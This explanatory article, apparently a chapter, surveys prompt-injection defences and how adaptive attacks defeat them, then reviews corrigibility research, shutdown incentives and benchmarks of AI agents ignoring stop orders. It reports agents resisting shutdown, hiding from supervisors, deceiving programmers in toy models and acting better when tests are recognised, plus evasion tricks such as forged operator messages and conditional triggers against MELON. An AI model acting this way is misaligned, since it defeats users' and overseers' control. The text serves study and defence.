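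In the automated attacks by Nasr and colleagues, a program repeatedly proposes a batch of wordings, scores how well each one works, and uses the best to produce the next batch. In one version a language model suggests the changes, and in another the scores are also used to train the attacking model. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

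Unlike a stranger sending one email, these attackers had plenty of computing power and many tries, and when they attacked a filter they could see its confidence score. The results therefore don't estimate how often an ordinary attack works. They do show that fixed lists are an unreliable test, since some defences that stopped nearly every attack on a list stopped almost none in the loop.

### Training models to rank instructions

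Developers can train a model to rank its sources of instruction. The company's standing instructions come first, the user's requests second, and text from tools has no authority. OpenAI researchers described such a hierarchy in 2024. In training, the model sees emails or web pages that contain instructions, and the developers reward it for carrying on with the user's task. The trained model tends to ignore injected instructions, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

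Nasr and colleagues attacked two defences that train models on examples of injection. Earlier attacks on the first, MetaSecAlign, had succeeded 2% of the time on a standard test, and the adaptive search raised this to 96%. Their attack on the second, StruQ, succeeded in every case they tried. It usually disguised the injected text as a message from the people who had set up the system, which exploits the priority models give to those people's instructions.

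Training a model on more prompt injection attacks does not necessarily make it harder to hijack. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH attacked a small model with two automated tools, then retrained it separately on each tool's successful attacks. At worst, new attacks hijacked the model trained on 7,132 attacks in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on 4,282. The researchers think the tools mostly reworded a few tricks. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the larger set of attacks gave the weaker defence in three of their four set-ups.

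Retraining can also make an agent less useful, because it may learn to quit whenever a text looks suspicious, leaving the user's task unfinished. The same researchers built a system called PIPETTE to avoid this. It rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Without an attack, the small model finished 65% of its tasks, up from 62% before.

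### Marking and filtering untrusted text

Marking changes how the untrusted text looks without changing the model. In spotlighting, a set of techniques from Microsoft researchers, the software may put delimiters around the text, insert a special character between its words or rewrite it in a code such as Base64. The prompt includes an explanation of the marking. Delimiters add almost no overhead, but a weaker model may misread encoded text. A related technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

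Nasr and colleagues tested sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, and a version of spotlighting that uses delimiters. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. One attack on sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step that the user's task required. Repeating the user's request does not help against this attack, because the injected step looks like part of that request.

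Attackers can also imitate the marking. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5*, reports Anthropic's advice to enclose untrusted text in tags that contain a random identifier. An attacker who can't guess the identifier can't forge a closing tag to make the rest of his text appear to come from someone else. The model may still follow an instruction inside the tags, so the tags are only one layer of protection.

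A filter is a separate model that checks incoming text and blocks anything that resembles an injection. It is also a neural network, and attackers can search for wordings that get past the filter and still work on the main model. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters and 71% against a fourth. Many of the successful texts read like routine office policy, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block a lot of genuine office mail. Blocking an email also removes the information the user wanted from it. In the Waterloo experiment, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more of one attack than PIPETTE did, but the agent using it finished only 16% of users' tasks. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against careless attackers, since they are easy to add.

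A defence called MELON checks the agent's behaviour by running it twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the data. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the data. This roughly doubles the computation, and the adaptive search still succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers did not know about the defence. When they had full knowledge of it, the rate rose to 95%, because they added a condition that switched their instruction off during the summary run.

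### Fixing the plan before reading the data

Since the model itself doesn't separate instructions from data, designers can also build that separation around it. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which fixes the agent's plan before any untrusted text arrives. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that builds on CaMeL, describes how the design works. One language model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program, which ordinary software runs. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't call tools, and only supplies the values the plan needs.

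Suppose the user asks the assistant to find the date of a picnic in Anna's email and send it to Ben. The plan might be:

1. Fetch Anna's latest email.
2. Have the second model extract the date.
3. Look up Ben's address in the user's contacts.
4. Send the date to that address.

If the email also contains an instruction to send the user's whole mailbox, the instruction has no effect, because no step sends the mailbox and the second model can't add one. The command is complete before the data arrives, as in a parameterised query.

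The attacker can still tamper with values. If the plan took Ben's address from the email instead of the contacts, the attacker could supply a false address and receive the message without changing any step. CaMeL therefore gives every value labels, called capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks these labels against a policy. For example, the policy might allow sending to an address from the user's contacts but not to one from a stranger's email.

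If the software and the policies are correct and the user's request is genuine, no wording in the data can add a step or send a value where the policy forbids it. This is a much stronger guarantee than training, marking or filtering can give, but it covers only the system's actions and doesn't ensure that the content is accurate. Anna's email can still give the wrong date. It can also lead the second model to write a summary in rhyme or leave out something that the sender wanted to hide.

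The design makes the system somewhat less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It is least suited to tasks whose steps depend on the data, such as "do whatever Anna asks", because nobody can plan the steps before reading her email. The user may have to approve such steps, and might do so out of habit.

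CaMeL also requires someone to write its policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends it for companies that can't retrain their models, since it works from outside the model. But its plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and some features of that language make a plan hard to check before it runs. The paper also compares CaMeL with simply restricting which services the agent can reach. If the agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can still leak data in a plausible message, so the check has to cover each message's content and destination.

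David C cites a simpler rule from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that reads strangers' mail could then summarise it, but could not search the user's files or send anything on the user's behalf. The rule is easy to understand and enforce, but it prevents the assistant from answering strangers' mail, which is why many people want one.

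### One try and a hundred

Testers usually report how often attacks succeed, but a rate means little without the number of tries. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and each try is independent. The chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 15 tries, the chance is 14%.

Tries are rarely independent, however. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single tries, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate was 33.6% with ten tries and 63% with a hundred, whereas independent tries would have given about 38% and 99%. Some tasks are harder to attack than others, and an attacker who has failed 50 times at one task will probably fail again.

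An attacker can also succeed more often than the average suggests, because he can test his text on his own copy of the assistant, where nobody sees his failures, and send out only the version that worked. If 99 versions fail in testing but the one he sends works on half of the inboxes it reaches, the earlier failures do not protect the victims. Testing on the real target is riskier. David C advises companies to log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine his text and the failures may reveal him early.

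### Success rates in 2026

The most widely used test grew out of a public competition run by Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the competition in a paper with co-authors from several AI companies and from government institutes in the UK and the US. Gray Swan reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent both took the harmful action and concealed it from the user. In MITRE's terms for industrial plants, the attacker had to manipulate both control and view. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

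Gray Swan built a benchmark from the attacks that worked across several models. On a 2026 version with 1,804 attacks, Anthropic reports success rates for Claude Fable 5.1 of 0.1% with one try and 1.0% with 15, compared with 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 with 15 tries. A few months earlier, Anthropic had reported 2.0% for Opus 5 on an older version, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The newer version has more attacks and scenarios, and Anthropic ran it with different safeguards, so a change in the test can more than double a model's rate.

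Anthropic also tests its models against attackers who adapt. In the coding test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios that it then used for the test. The results for Fable 5.1 were:

| Test | Tries per scenario | Successful tries | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, with probes | 200 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
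| Operating a computer's screen, no added safeguards | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Operating a computer's screen, with probes | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browser, no added safeguards | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Web browser, with probes and a check on actions | 10 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The probes inspect what the tools return before the model acts on it. In the coding test they cut the number of successful tries by more than three quarters, but with 200 tries the attacker still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Without probes, Opus 5 did worse than Fable 5.1, with 91% of tries succeeding, despite its low rate on the benchmark. Anthropic considers this attacker much better placed than a real one, who would not know the scenario in advance and would risk detection with each try. That view is reasonable for a stranger sending an email, but less so for an attacker who can install the same coding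 assistant and practise on it.

Much of Fable 5.1's weakness in the coding test came from another safeguard. When a separate filter flags a request as possible hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to one. A protection against misuse by users had therefore made the agent easier for outsiders to hijack. The zero success rate may overstate Fable 5.1's own resistance, though, because the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, and these may have contained the most effective attacks.

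The browser test recorded no successful attacks, but this result also has limits. Anthropic's testers developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and reused them without adapting them to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 3%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. It also refused malicious requests from its own users less often than the other models in the comparison, which is a separate weakness from prompt injection. In December, Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how often models fail within 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close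 behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, failed 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Gray Swan writes its own tests for the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the tracker a better guide than a public list of attacks. But Gray Swan also supplied the benchmark and the coding attacker in Anthropic's reports, so most of these figures depend on one firm's judgement of what a strong attack is. The companies' own reports were hard to compare as of June 2026. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic published rates for repeated tries, OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks, and Google published no injection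 figures for its Gemini 3 models.

Attacks on the open web have so far been cruder than those in these tests. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes searches for such attacks by Google and the security firm Forcepoint. Google found many pranks and harmless requests, such as asking an assistant to change its tone, along with attempts to steal passwords or delete files. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can spend money. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although several sites shared the same templates. Forcepoint's researchers consider an assistant a low risk if it can only summarise web pages, but a valuable target if it can send email, run commands or make payments.

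## Whether an AI system will accept correction

An AI agent could receive its own operator's order to stop, understand it correctly and carry on working. This differs from prompt injection, which makes an agent carry out a stranger's order. Device 7 can't ignore an order this way, because its program closes the valve without considering alternatives. An agent that picks actions for their expected results can compare stopping with continuing, and for many goals continuing has the better expected result.

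### Why a goal can count against stopping

An AI system may resist shutdown because being shut down would stop it from achieving its goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can work out that being switched off would mean no coffee, it has a reason to disable its off switch, even without a survival instinct. The same is true of most goals, since few are easier to reach after a shutdown. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and others have since tried to prove versions of it. In some simplified worlds, the best plan for most possible goals avoids shutdown.

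Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a system may have many goals at once. If one of them is to respect what people want, the system has a reason to stop when they ask, and whether it does depends on how much weight each goal carries. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that a result about most possible goals is little help in predicting how any particular agent will behave. That seems right, because training does not draw goals at random. The argument shows that systems can have an incentive to resist shutdown, which designers need to remove or outweigh, but not that every capable system will act on it.

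### A button that the agent leaves alone

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a system as "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers correct it. The paper sets four requirements. The system should tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or builds other systems.

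They then studied a smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and set five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent a press.
3. It does not try to cause one.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

An agent rewarded for shutting down when someone presses its off button may still deceive its programmers to make a press less likely if the reward is too small. Suppose the agent scores 10 if it keeps running and c if someone presses the button and it shuts down. The chance of a press is 50%. By deceiving the programmers, the agent can lower that chance to 10%, but its score for running drops to 9. Its average score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c if it is honest and 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c if it deceives them, so deception scores higher whenever c is below 7.75.

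If the agent can instead give up the point to alarm the programmers, so that they press the button 90% of the time, it gains by doing so whenever c is above 10.25. Such an agent might do deliberate harm to get itself switched off. It leaves the button alone only when c lies between the two figures, and this range shrinks as manipulation requires a smaller sacrifice. If manipulation requires no sacrifice, c has to be exactly 10.

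Designers can try to make the agent score the same whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button, an approach called utility indifference. However, an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that the agent might take the button apart if the pieces were slightly useful for something else. The agent also does nothing to prepare for a shutdown order, so it may build other agents that ignore one, according to *Human Control* (2023). Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all five requirements.

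They also doubted that penalties for deception would work, because an agent with a motive to deceive would look for ways of misleading people that the penalty's definition did not cover. They compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

### Learning from interruptions

An agent that is still learning may learn the wrong lesson from being stopped. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn more numerical reward. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes then earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting them, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which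 nobody intended. Another agent might learn to disable the button that stops it.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it eventually learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. In their model, pressing a stop button temporarily replaces the agent's actions without changing what it observes. Early presses must sometimes fail, because an agent always stopped at the same point might never learn what happens after it. The chance that a press works therefore starts below 1 and approaches 1 over time, which makes the scheme poorly suited to a machine that can do serious harm while it learns.

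Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate how good each action is in each situation. After every step, they update the estimate using the sum of the reward and the value of what comes next. For that value, Q-learning uses the best action available next, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes. If the operator shuts the robot down outside, Q-learning still gives "go outside" credit for the box the robot could have carried, while Sarsa gives it credit only for a shutdown. Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible and Sarsa is not, although a small change fixes Sarsa by making it use the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong proved that even an idealised agent, one that learns to do well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, can be safely interruptible.

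Earlier work left open how interruptions affect methods that search directly for the behaviour with the highest total reward. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) found that such methods treat interruptions as part of the world and can learn to avoid them, for example by hiding from the supervisor. It also found that whether a method ignores interruptions depends on whether the forced action enters its calculation, and not, as *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) had proposed, on whether it learns about the behaviour it is currently following or about some other behaviour. One version of Sarsa, for instance, learns about its own behaviour and still ignores interruptions. The drawback of ignoring interruptions is that an agent that learns as if its chosen actions always took effect will not learn to avoid damaging its own motors.

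*AI Safety Gridworlds* also lists policy gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, among those that are not safely interruptible without changes. This matters only if people interrupt the model during training and the interrupted runs count towards its rewards. Safe interruptibility also covers only what an agent learns from interruptions, but a language model has read about off switches in its training text before anyone interrupts it.

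### The off-switch game

An indifferent agent will not resist a shutdown, but it has no reason to keep the switch working. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for an agent that does. In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth some amount U to a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it does not know U, which may be negative. She can judge the action when she sees it, but could not have written down her preferences in advance. The robot has three options:

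- It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

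If the human is rational, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than its other options, because she presses the off switch only when the action would do harm. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot considers both good and bad outcomes possible.

The result depends on the robot treating the human's decision as information. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1 and the robot should act. The robot also has to be uncertain about the action's value. If it is sure that the action is worth 10, waiting and acting are equally good, and any chance that the human will make a mistake makes acting better.

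Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring is sometimes wrong. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer her a big red off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they calculate how much better waiting is than the next best option:

advantage of waiting = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance of correction

Responsiveness measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow an action rises with the action's value. A correction is a human decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for the human's decision when it is uncertain about the action's value and the human judges well. It has less reason to wait when it expects a clearly good or bad result and the human often overrules it. If the human is, on average, more likely to allow worse actions, the robot never gains by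 waiting.

### When someone tampers with the human's signal

The game has no attacker, but it is easy to add one. Suppose that someone inverts the human's signal with chance e, turning "stop" into "go" and "go" into "stop". The good action then goes ahead with chance 1 − e and the bad one with chance e:

value of deferring = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Acting at once is still worth 2, so deferring is better only while e is below 0.4. Above that, a robot trying to do its best for the human will act without deferring to her.

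Some kinds of tampering weaken this incentive more than others. An attacker who can only turn "stop" into "go" reduces the value of deferring to 6 − 4e, which never falls below 2, so the robot loses nothing by deferring. An attacker who can only forge "stop" reduces it to 6 − 6e, so the robot does better not to defer once e exceeds two thirds.

More generally, suppose the action is worth +10 with chance p and −10 otherwise, where p is at least one half. Deferring then beats acting only if e, the channel's error rate, is less than 1 − p, the chance that the robot is wrong. A robot that is 60% sure of its plan will defer even if tampering affects almost 40% of signals, but one that is 99% sure will defer only if tampering affects fewer than 1%. This holds even if the robot's confidence is misplaced, which is when people most need to stop it.

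This is the trade-off behind the threshold for acting on doubtful orders, but here the machine does the calculation, using its own estimate of e. If the estimate is too low, the robot will obey an attacker who captures the channel. If it is too high, the robot will ignore genuine orders, which an attacker could cause by sending many obvious forgeries. Authentication keeps out strangers' orders and, by lowering e, also gives this kind of robot a better reason to obey the operator.

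### Mistaken humans and private information

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game's solution to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. The robot still needs a realistic picture of the mistakes people make.

To accept correction, an AI system that is uncertain about its goals also needs a realistic picture of what people want. Soares and colleagues raised this problem before the off-switch game existed. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction but leave it uncertain about what satisfies them, expecting to correct it by showing their displeasure. The agent instead studies whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. It takes people's protests as evidence that they are dissatisfied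 now, not that satisfaction was the wrong thing to maximise. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise limits the off-switch result to agents with well-founded uncertainty and a correct model of people as the source of their goals.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of their game, in which the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. A robot that could learn about U in some other way might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Designers can't solve this by making the robot extremely unsure of people's wishes, because it would then be of little use. The loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from.

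The robot may also know something that the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with an AI assistant that helps someone delete files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained a piece of code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

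| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user must decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0 she should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 on average. On version 2.0 she should agree, because running it is worth +2 on average. This policy is worth 1 on average over all four combinations. The pair does better if the assistant runs the older code without asking, which is worth 1 on average, and asks only about the newer code, which is worth 2.5 on average because she refuses on version 1.0. That policy is worth 1.75, so the assistant sometimes bypasses the user even though she is perfectly rational and it shares her goals exactly.

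An obvious remedy is to let the assistant tell her which code it has. She can then make the right choice in every case, and asking first is worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But they also found cases in which partial measures, such as limited communication, a better-informed human or a less well-informed AI, made the best policy less deferential. An AI that monitors thousands of sensors can't report everything, so its designers may have to accept somewhat worse results if they want it always to ask first. In the file example, the result would be worse by 0.75.

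Some later proposals don't depend on uncertainty about what people want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent several separate goals, including keeping its off switch working. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the scheme as lexicographic, meaning that no amount of success on a lower-ranked goal makes up for a loss on a higher-ranked one. The scheme provably meets its own criteria for corrigibility in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) converts an existing goal into one whose pursuit satisfies four of Soares and colleagues' five requirements. An extension covers the remaining requirement, which concerns building other agents. Both results apply to goals that designers can specify exactly, but developers can't yet write a chosen goal into a language model.

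### No preference about how long to run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley takes another approach, considering an agent that can raise or lower the chance that someone presses its shutdown button. In Thorstad's account, Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, predicts its own later choices and does not mind tampering with the button in itself. Such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

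Thorstad replies with a story about his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when he tells it to. A request can change what an agent prefers, because it suggests that continuing would be dangerous and because an agent that cares about people's wishes may object to defying them. This is a fair criticism of the theorem as an argument for catastrophe, but it is less reassuring to a designer, who can't be sure that training has produced an agent that cares about people's wishes.

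Thornley's own solution is an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length. It prefers collecting three coins to collecting one if both runs last five steps, but has no preference between a two-step run and a five-step run. It therefore has no reason to give anything up for a longer run by resisting shutdown. In 2026 Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained simple agents in small grid worlds to behave this way. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length of run, and chose between lengths almost at random.

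Thorstad objects that this approach hurts performance. If an agent can press a button to delay its shutdown and collect far more coins, it will press the button only about half the time, however many coins are at stake. This behavior would seriously handicap a robot that is supposed to recharge its own battery. *Corrigibility Transformation* also notes the loss of performance, and adds that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty, so it may act on plans for a future it almost certainly won't have.

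### ControlBench

These proofs concern agents that maximise a defined quantity. A language model's tendencies come from training, so researchers have to test whether it accepts correction. In several experiments, some models got around a shutdown to finish a task. However, Thorstad cites evidence that the instructions were ambiguous, since clearer ones stopped the behaviour in three leading models.

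Li, Feng and Sun introduced a larger test, ControlBench, in *Position* (May 2026). It has 900 tasks in six categories, including gathering information about internal systems, stealing hidden prompts and setting up lasting access to a computer. They gave the tasks to an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and could execute commands, edit files and browse the web. By their measure, the agent failed to yield in 63% of the tasks. Adding published safety instructions reduced this to 58%, and a system that selected such instructions automatically reduced it to 59%. For gathering internal information, the failure rate was at least 90% in all three set-ups.

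Li and colleagues conclude that current safeguards do not make agents controllable, but their test measures controllability poorly. Each task is supposed to include a condition that the agent must respect, such as a stop signal or a limit on its permissions. However, the selection criteria allow this condition to be implicit, and none of the published sample tasks contains a stop order. One task is to add a login key for permanent remote access, and another is to collect a company's secret keys for a guide on managing keys securely. An AI model judges whether the agent's behaviour was harmful, not whether the agent obeyed a restriction.

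The 63% therefore combines refusing a harmful request with yielding to an order to stop. These can conflict, because an agent that carries out a harmful request is obeying the person who made it. Some of the tasks are also hard to classify as harmful. In one, the agent acts as a Linux specialist and reads system messages to diagnose a driver conflict, which is ordinary technical work. Li and colleagues describe agents that acknowledged a restriction and then pursued the same goal in another way. That is much closer to a failure of control, but the percentages do not count such cases separately.

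The small effect of the safeguards is also uncertain. The unprotected agent had 15 minutes per task and up to eight retries, while the protected ones had ten minutes and up to five retries. This difference could account for part of the gap of four or five points.

### Stop orders in the middle of a task

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) tests newer models and measures obedience to stop orders much more directly. It cuts off a recording of an agent's work partway through, inserts a request to stop and tests how a model responds. It uses 50 tasks from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, which are collections of programming and command-line tasks, and SWE-chat, which consists of real developers' sessions with AI agents. Combining these tasks with six wordings of the request, ten positions in each recording and seven models gave 63,000 tests.

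The instructions identified a trusted operator by her key, and the model could have the software check the request's signature before deciding whether to comply. Under these conditions, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The failure rates of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% on any of the three. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, a much smaller model, failed to comply with 11.7% of requests on Terminal-Bench.

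In an earlier set of runs, the same requests had arrived as plain text, with no trusted operator and no way to check a signature. Biyani and colleagues also hid a stop request in files and database results that the models read during their work. In that case the right response was to ignore it. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | Ignored a genuine stop, signature check available | Ignored a genuine stop, no check | Obeyed a planted stop, no check |
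|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

When models had no way to verify a shutdown request, those that obeyed genuine requests most readily were mostly also the easiest for an outsider to stop. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests but obeyed only one planted request. When it could verify requests, it obeyed every genuine one on Terminal-Bench, so its earlier refusals look more like caution about prompt injection than resistance to shutdown. The off-switch game with an attacker predicts the same pattern, although these models are not known to make any such calculation. However, the runs differed in several ways,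 and naming a trusted operator and reminding the model about verification may have helped as much as the signature itself. The counts for planted requests are also small, and those requests all used the same wording.

Doubt about the sender does not explain every failure. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the software had confirmed the signature. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When a request to stop mentioned that the budget was almost used up, Kimi K3 took this as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Other failures may be little more than mistakes, since in nearly a fifth of the SWE-chat cases the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

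The low rates for the best models may also make them look somewhat better than they are. Other AI models judged the SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench transcripts to be almost certainly tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. The SWE-chat transcripts were harder for the judges to recognise as tests, and four of the seven models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5, complied with every request there. All the models were working on goals that a user had given them, so the results don't show how a model would respond if it had acquired its own goal in training. Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent could pass their test by manipulating its operator into never sending a stop order.

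## Arguments that advanced AI cannot be controlled

No set of tests, including Biyani and colleagues' tests of stop requests, can cover every situation an AI system may meet. Some researchers argue that better testing or design will never solve this problem, because nobody could control a sufficiently advanced AI even in principle. They are mostly concerned with superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field. Their arguments draw on a theorem about computer programs, a law from cybernetics and a paradox about obedience.

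### A program that does harm only if another one stops

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell which will happen, correctly and in finite time, for every program and input. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. The predictor would be wrong about that program, so it cannot exist. This result is called the undecidability of the halting problem.

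Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply it to safety. To contain an AI, they argue, people would need a procedure that takes any program and input and always determines correctly whether running them will harm humans. They call this procedure Harm and show that it cannot exist:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then performs an action that harms humans.
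3. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful action. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets there.
4. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T stops.
5. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would reveal whether T stops, for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible.

To extend this argument to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues must also assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its operations harms humans. To contain the machine, people would then have to judge whether arbitrary programs harm humans.

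The proof about Harm is sound but easy to overinterpret. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, points out that the theorem rules out a single procedure for all programs, but not a proof about one particular program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

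An example that Alfonseca and colleagues used to show the difficulty now supports CSER's point. The busy beaver problem asks which program of a given size writes the most symbols before it stops, and no procedure solves it for every size. In 2021 the researchers noted that nobody had been able to prove that about 40 programs, with only five internal states each, run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state cases.

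*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. That may well be true, but people can put limits on behaviour that they can't predict. For example, everyone can be sure that a chess program's next move will be legal, even though few people can predict the move.

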